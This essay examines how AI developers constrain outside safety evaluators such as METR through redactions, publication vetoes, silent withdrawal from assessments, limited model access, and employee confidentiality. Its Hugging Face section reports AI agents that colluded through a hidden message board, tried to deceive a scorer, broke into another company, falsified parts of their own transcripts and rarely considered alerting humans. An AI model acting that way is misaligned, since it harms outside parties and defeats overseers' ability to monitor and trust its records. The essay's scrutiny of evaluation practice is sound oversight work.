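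The report's conclusion about risk also required METR to judge how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. METR extrapolated to a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, then adopted a more cautious upper limit of 20 hours. In its summary of OpenAI's assurances, METR supports this limit only by stating that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. Readers can see the limit and METR's opinion that it is justified, but they cannot check the information that made METR more confident. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on such information.

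### Anthropic's veto over METR's reviews

Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that a model is safe enough, and METR then writes a critique of it. Anthropic can redact its own report and can also review METR's critique before publication.

The first of these reviews concerned sabotage, meaning the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria:

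- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small and considered them justified on balance. The redactions covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR agreed that publishing these details could plausibly help competitors.

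Some of the redacted information mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued partly from continuity, saying that earlier models had not caused a catastrophe and the new ones were not dramatically more capable. To judge this, METR needed an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had given METR such an estimate, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but it kept the figures secret. METR called these the only redactions material to its assessment and still thought Anthropic was right to make them. It also disclosed that it could not directly verify the estimates.

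Anthropic reviewed METR's own text before publication because the two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the text. Again, the two had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for redacting sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if any redactions occurred. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said this veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and it wants future review to cover redactions only.

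Anthropic did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and told readers it had done so. It also checked the reasons Anthropic gave for five redactions in Anthropic's report. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic cited "public safety reasons" for the fifth, and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside.

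Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This makes a veto harder to use quietly, because if METR had announced a review and nothing had appeared, readers would have known to ask why.

In May, METR published a more critical review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluding that Anthropic had not given adequate evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees estimated the probability that the model might replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was "<50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the probability was very low.

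METR also found an inaccuracy in Anthropic's published statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five participants had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had the same veto as before, but it let the criticism appear and requested no redactions.

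This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates embarrassing criticism, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. A developer would then have a much stronger motive to use a veto. None of the three reviews came close to that conclusion. In all of them METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low or very low, although in May it did so partly because of outside evidence.

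### Criticism that disappears before publication

A developer can reduce the criticism in a published review without deleting any of it, by fixing problems before publication. METR's first review of Anthropic originally listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered some points in conversation or in writing, the published version listed three significant and nine minor issues, a few of them new.

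This is usually good, since a review is meant to improve the work. But someone who reads only the final version may think the developer's original case was stronger than it was. In 2026 METR addressed this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the original report and one that took Anthropic's changes into account, with an appendix on the differences. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, the second review listed two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. METR (2026) recommended that readers consult the first review.

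The May review shows why the earlier version is worth keeping. When METR updated the text, it removed its criticism of the survey claim because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim. Without the earlier version, readers would have had no easy way to learn that METR had found the mistake.

### Review on four listed grounds

A contract can also limit the reasons a developer may object. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, its contractual review rights covered only user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The agreements expressly let the researchers publish findings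 inconvenient for Anthropic.

The researchers never saw users' conversations. They wrote questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations per study. Anthropic's software then grouped similar answers into clusters with short descriptions. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it with the researchers, and later reviewed the researchers' drafts.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives figures for the first check:

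| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic gave the researchers a brief reason each time. It shared most of the clusters that described misuse of Claude and withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. The Oxford figure leaves out one question. Anthropic removed all the results for that question because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading clusters. That may have been sensible, but researchers would normally make such judgements about research quality themselves.

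At the second check, Anthropic asked researchers to correct some of their descriptions of its software. Anthropic says it had no control over their conclusions. It also published the exact data the groups had received, so other people can test the interpretations, though not against the clusters Anthropic withheld.

A closed list protects researchers better than an informal understanding does. If Anthropic objected to an unflattering conclusion on some other ground, the researchers could point to the contract. The protection depends on how broadly the contract defines the grounds. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published, for example, make an evaluator's own work product confidential. A definition like that would turn the third ground into something close to a general right of approval. Anthropic could also cite "research accuracy" to keep disputing a result it disliked, unless someone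 else had the final word.

When Anthropic announced the programme's results, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up. The studies also examined ordinary use, and a finding that people often bring consequential work to Claude poses little threat to the company. Nobody has shown publicly that a developer would accept the same four grounds for an investigation of an incident.

### Approval of the evidence, but not of the report

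Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's early 2026 assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR published the results in May. The pilot agreements did not give the companies a right to approve the public text, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a process in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and they could have it redacted or anonymised. METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added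 some information after they commented.

For the text as a whole, the companies had advance notice and an informal chance to correct facts, but they had a right to redact only their own non-public information. METR was free to reach its own conclusions, though it might have struggled to defend one in public if a company had withheld the supporting evidence. A conclusion could also have revealed confidential information, for example if METR had written that a company's monitoring was inadequate when the company had never discussed its monitoring publicly.

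The companies had no formal control over the wording, but METR says that its need for good working relationships affected some of its choices.

### What a redaction statement covers

When a developer has removed material, an evaluator can publish a redaction statement to tell readers whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions, without revealing what was removed. To do this, the evaluator has to see the full information and then compare its conclusions with the evidence that readers will see.

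At the top of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where noted, there was no "additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participant. If METR had considered a redaction highly relevant, it would have added a note or qualified this statement. This rules out one serious worry, that METR knew of an important fact against its conclusions and had to publish as if it didn't. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, which METR itself calls subjective. METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't qualify the statement for any of them.

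A redaction could hide an incident without affecting the evaluator's conclusion. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator about five occasions on which its agents exceeded their limits, one of which involved an outside company. The evaluator concludes that such agents sometimes exceed their limits. If the developer removes the case involving the outside company, the other four still support that conclusion. The evaluator can then truthfully state that the redaction did not affect it, even though the outside company would want to know about the incident. The same problem could arise with redactions in an investigation of an actual incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

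A redaction statement also covers only what someone removed from a draft. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report left out some information that Anthropic gave METR in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether those omissions were justified. The section of Anthropic's report that METR reviewed in May contained no specific redactions, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence. A developer can therefore make no unjustified redactions and still withhold a great deal by leaving it out of the report. An evaluator also can't judge the importance of information it never received.

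Marking each redaction where it occurs, as Anthropic does, is more useful than making a single statement for a whole report. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 gives two general reasons for redacting text: it might increase the risk of misuse, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Because the redactions are marked, readers can see which arguments are missing some of their evidence. METR confirmed in its 2025 review that the marks were accurate, which gave readers some assurance that nothing had been removed elsewhere. The *Frontier Risk Report* used one general statement for all four companies, with added notes where METR thought them necessary. Readers can't tell from the general statement which company asked for the most redactions.

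### Silent exit

A redaction statement only covers a report that exists, and METR also let companies withdraw from the *Frontier Risk Report* without the public being told. A company could do so for any reason, at any point before it approved the release of any of its non-public information. METR prepared its private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then withdraw.

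METR thanked four companies for taking part. It did not specify in its executive summary whether any other company started and then withdrew, and nothing suggests that one did. The option to withdraw still affects how readers should interpret this kind of assessment.

Suppose an evaluator assesses ten developers and makes serious findings about three of them, two of which then withdraw without public notice. The published report covers eight developers and contains one serious case, so readers see a rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 30%. Every sentence in the report may be accurate, and the evaluator may truthfully state that no redaction affected its conclusions about the remaining eight.

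Exits can also make the industry look worse than it is. A developer with a clean result might leave because its lawyers are nervous or its staff are too busy. If two such developers left and all three with serious findings stayed, readers would see three cases in eight, or 37.5%, when the true rate is 30%. But a developer with a bad result has an extra reason to leave, so exits are more likely to make the industry look better than it is.

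The evaluator could correct much of this by publishing only the number of exits. Readers of the first report would then know that one of the eight remaining developers had serious findings and that two more had left with unknown results, so the true total would be between one and three out of ten, or 10% to 30%. That range is wide, but it includes the right answer, and readers would know not to rely on 12.5%. As with Irregular's clients, though, even a bare number can help reporters work out which company is meant.

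The case for a silent exit is that some developers might not take part without it. A company that lets outsiders examine its internal models can't know beforehand what they will find, so it may want a way out before it agrees. If all three developers with serious problems refused to join an assessment without this option, the public report would cover the other seven and contain no serious cases. With the option, two of the three still disappear from the report, but the public learns about the third. The evaluator can also tell the other two privately about the problems it found, which gives them a chance to fix them.

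If all ten developers would have taken part anyway, the option gains nothing and keeps two serious cases from the public. Whether it is worth offering depends mainly on how many developers would refuse without it. This number is hard to measure because a developer negotiating with an evaluator has a reason to sound reluctant.

An evaluator could instead name the participants at the start, much as Anthropic let METR say it was reviewing Anthropic's reports. Any departure would then be visible. But even a developer that left for an innocent reason would come under suspicion, so a cautious company might decide not to join.

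## Limits on what an investigator may see

An evaluator can report only on what its access terms let it examine. These limits apply before the evaluator writes the report, so no redaction marks show what it couldn't examine. Readers learn about the limits only if the evaluator describes them and the contract allows it to.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues, who documented how little time evaluators often get, propose a common vocabulary for describing access. They treat access to the model, information about it, and evaluation time as separate matters.

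Evaluators with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. White-box access lets them inspect and alter all the model's internal workings.

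The information developers give evaluators ranges from only yes-or-no assurances to complete internal test reports and transcripts. OpenAI, for example, once gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own test results. Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What its findings can support |
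|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without safety training; basic information; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance, and the discovery of obvious dangers |
| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | Better estimates of the most a model can do and of how well its safeguards hold up |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus the model's full internal workings and the developer's complete test reports; more than 20 business days | The best available evidence about hidden abilities, and a check on the developer's own results |

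An evaluator that gets a model to produce a working attack has shown that the model can do it, whatever level of access the evaluator had. How much a clean result shows depends much more on access. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator with time for only 300 runs has a 74% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Access to the model's probabilities can shorten the work, because the evaluator can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the ability to carry it out, and fine-tuning can bring that ability out.

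Extensive access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator could read everything about a model's training data and still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that only inspecting the model's internals would reveal. Extra access also helps little if the evaluator doesn't have time to use it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues read AL1, the lowest access level, as the minimum under the code. The week or less that some evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall below that minimum. They think developers could provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a model whose developer keeps its inner workings private.

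These levels describe tests of what a model could do. To learn what models have done, an investigator depends mainly on logs, and needs contract terms that specify who selects the logs and which dates they cover.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked on contract to METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let them describe the scope and terms of their work, which they did in detail.

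The incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use one specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on it. The test's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless for this purpose in 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them noticed that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store from which they install software.

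Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by another route. They tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

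OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period in scope. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the three investigators read came from the last seven of those 18 days. They saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced Artifactory and wiped the earlier messages, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from that period. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary on Redwood's website, gives the period in scope as 7–13 July, which is closer to what the investigators examined.

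The dates suit an account of how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but they exclude a good deal of related activity. OpenAI reports that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and that they continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July.

The agreement also listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
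- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The others resemble questions in a post METR had published the day before the agreement, on what an outside investigation of this kind should cover. METR had also asked whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left out these questions. The three investigators were there to study the agents, and the agreement also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

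METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request records.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. It accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is an understandable precaution with a model that has just helped to break into another company, but it left the investigators without even the black-box access of AL1. They had a great deal of information about HPIM's past behaviour, including its raw chain of thought, but could not test how it would behave under different conditions.

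### How the records arrived

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, each time giving them more data or more time to work on it.

| Visit | Message board | Transcripts | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
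| 5–6 August | 1.2 million entries | About 285 | A clearer picture, but with most of the relevant activity missing |
| 15–16 August | 1.2 million entries | About 1,300 | Nearly complete for the agents and dates in scope |

The entries are far more numerous than the messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them.

The extra visits changed the findings. On the third visit, METR learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while the machine ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified steps. METR had also mistaken the word "PHASEONE", which appears throughout the messages, for a stage of some large project. It later learned that the word was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. A report written after the two planned days would have missed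 the falsified steps and might have repeated the mistake about "PHASEONE".

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data. To save time, they offered to proceed without it as long as they could describe what was missing, and OpenAI accepted. In their next draft, they warned that the transcripts probably contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then repeated the analysis on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to see a more complete set.

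The investigators' right to describe the gaps may have helped them get more data. Without providing more, OpenAI would have had to let them report publicly that they had not seen most of the attack. A contract that made the access terms confidential would have removed the pressure to share more.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages. This was awkward because the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch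 GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them to appear word for word, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, and the report marks where.

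OpenAI's comments went beyond redaction, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone. It made no such claim in August, although it stood by its substantive conclusions.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics of the report argued that an inquiry under such terms could not be independent. The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the records and could remove non-public facts. It could also decline to invite the same people back after the next incident. Critics also objected to the small team, the missing model, and the use of a participant in the attack to analyse the evidence. Some wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as air crash investigators,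 and wanted the law to require companies to cooperate after a serious incident.

METR has been careful about such claims in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under NDA, and that nobody should describe the models as "audited". In August 2026, METR did call its work an independent investigation and an excellent precedent.

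The two sides partly mean different things by "independent". The investigators reached their own conclusions from original records and stand by them. The critics are concerned with who decided what would be investigated. They are right on that point, because the terms gave OpenAI control over the scope, and the investigators could not change that by working carefully.

The investigators' best reply is that they told readers about the limits, including the missing data, the unreliable analysis and the influence of their relationship with OpenAI. The copy of the report on Redwood Research's site, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists the dates in scope directly above the redaction statement, so readers see both before any findings.

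They also tested how much they had seen by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 messages to the exact step where an agent wrote them. For six more, they identified the likely agent but not the step, usually because part of the transcript was missing. They could not trace the remaining message.

From a sample of 100 messages, one of them untraced, METR estimates that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity. The sample supports the first figure slightly less firmly than METR's wording suggests, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true share of nearly 5%. Even 5% would be a small gap, far below the 70% that was missing after the second visit.

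Both estimates apply to the main message board during the days in scope. Agents also communicated in other ways, such as through files on outside services, but METR believes this was a small minority of the total. Neither estimate covers May or the days after 13 July.

At the top of the report, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Like the statement in the *Frontier Risk Report*, this covers only the investigators' own conclusions. The statement could still be true if OpenAI had removed a detail about its safeguards, because the investigators reach no conclusion about safeguards.

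### Which conclusions survive

The account of what the agents did is sound because the investigators had nearly all of the agents' own messages, and Hugging Face's records support parts of the timeline. The figure of 700 attackers is approximate because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. An error of 100 either way would not change the finding that hundreds of agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, worked together to attack an outside company.

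The agents' reasoning also clearly shows that they joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Few seem to have thought of warning anyone. An automated search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that did. These searches sometimes missed things, so there may have been others.

The explanation of why it happened is weaker. METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and that this led them to the message board. The sequence of events and the agents' reasoning both fit this account. The natural test would be to rerun HPIM with only solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for other agents and other companies' systems. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that, and according to OpenAI, nobody inside could either. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the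 company's training of agents to collaborate in certain cases also contributed, but the investigators could not follow this up because it was out of scope.

The finding that agents falsified their records only on a small scale warrants the most caution. METR acknowledges that a successful larger deception might leave no trace, and its searches had already missed some of the small cases. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By its own account, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines running Artifactory by 19 July, so they could have altered messages from the period in scope before the copy was made. METR thinks this unlikely, since it saw no successful attempt to delete a message and little reason for one. It could not check, because the later days were out of scope and it had no transcripts from them.

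The report supports no conclusion about OpenAI's conduct. It does not assess whether the company should have noticed the message boards in May, whether its fixes were adequate, or how serious the compromise of its systems became. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their report does not confirm OpenAI's.

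Even so, the public is better off with this report than with OpenAI's account alone. The falsified transcripts and the scale of the agents' cooperation are serious findings, and OpenAI allowed the report to include them.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began by giving METR selected documents. For its 2025 review of the sabotage report, METR (2025) received materials that included an unredacted draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also received the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR could ask for more, but an outsider has to know what to ask for.

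In September 2026 METR agreed to investigate the incidents in which Claude models broke out of Irregular's tests, and Anthropic promised to publish the terms of METR's access. Published terms would let readers see the limits of an investigation without relying on the investigator to mention each one.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. These details come from Anthropic's announcement, not from the contract,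 and METR did not immediately comment.

The main improvement over OpenAI's August terms is that the evaluators are already inside when an incident happens. They can search internal tools for records that nobody thought to give them. They also have far more time. Three people on site for six days put in 18 working days in total, which a team of six matches in three days.

Published accounts differ on whether the deal prevents METR from seeing certain material or only lets Anthropic redact it later. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's internal structure) "will remain off limits". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describe much the same categories as grounds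 for redaction. Both could be true, but the difference matters because METR can tell readers whether a withheld document was important only if it was allowed to see it.

Each exclusion has an obvious justification. Customers did not agree to let METR read their data, companies need to speak candidly with their lawyers, and a rival could copy a disclosed architecture. But each exclusion could leave a gap in an investigation. If Claude misused a customer's account, for example, METR could publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but it might have to rely on Anthropic's description of what the model took.

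Legal privilege could be the widest exclusion after a serious incident, because lawyers often direct a company's internal inquiry. Privilege normally protects communications made for legal advice and not the underlying facts, so the logs should still be available, but an internal memo on who had ignored a warning might not be. The effect of the architecture exclusion depends on how broadly Anthropic defines it. A narrow definition would let METR study how training produced a behaviour, which OpenAI's terms ruled out in August. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect is sometimes also relevant to a model's risks, and that this has led to disputes.

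Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, which chose METR, because banks do not choose their regulators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, noting that big banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects METR's staff to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add people as its models improve. The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern, since one week of agents' activity was far more than three people could read.

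METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Stricter control makes some sense here because a careless detail could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

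METR's list of its publications, *Updates*, includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report published since the deal, on 20 October and 5 November, but no report on the Claude incidents. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the list omits METR's August report on OpenAI. OpenAI ran its own pilot with one employee each from METR and Redwood Research. METR published a report on that pilot on 22 October, with some findings redacted.

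## What a developer's staff may tell an outside evaluator

A contract that gives an evaluator access to a developer's records does not free the developer's employees to discuss them. Each employee has separately promised the employer confidentiality, and that promise stays in force during the evaluation. An engineer who tells an evaluator something the company hasn't approved may break that promise, even if the evaluator has signed an NDA and never publishes the information.

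Evaluators need to talk with a developer's staff because they can't request a record they don't know exists. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees who talk to outsiders, "They tell you what you're missing."

### What employees risk

An employee who says too much can lose their job, and at OpenAI they could once have lost shares they had already earned as well. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites Jacob Hilton, a former employee, who wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had historically threatened staff with the loss of vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality.

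OpenAI also used exit agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI ended the practice in May 2024 and told former staff that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. Hilton welcomed the change but warned that staff might still fear being fired and sued if they disclosed risks.

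OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith through the channels it lists. OpenAI also runs an anonymous reporting line and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. An outside evaluator is neither a government agency nor part of the company, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator can't safely rely on these promises. California's whistleblower protections wouldn't cover the conversation either, according to Charlie Bullock's reading of the law.

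### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were safety researchers at OpenAI who had all worked on a 2025 paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, which lets people check how an AI agent reaches its decisions. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what happened to them.

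In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the second proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

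Greenblatt then became one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with them. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how far the investigation should go. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

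On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company began a leak investigation, in which its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some had set their Signal messages with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the security team named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

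The dismissals became public on 1 October. In its first statement, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The Journal later reported that OpenAI suspected leaks about the internal designs of its models. Both reports may describe the same information, but "infrastructure" could also mean the computer systems on which the models run.

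On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to support open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with those groups.

The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been the company's main technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify which statements it objected to or when he had made them. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni says OpenAI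 told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. That suggests OpenAI objected to how Wang used it, but the spokeswoman didn't elaborate.

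OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models open to monitoring.

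### Evidence on each side

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs. Anthropic withholds the same kind of information from METR, even under a much broader access deal. OpenAI also had grounds to object if employees discussed sensitive work with an outsider through auto-deleting messages on an unapproved app.

OpenAI had also tolerated strong public criticism from the people it later fired. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them just for being outspoken, though a company may tolerate general criticism and still object to employees helping an outside investigation.

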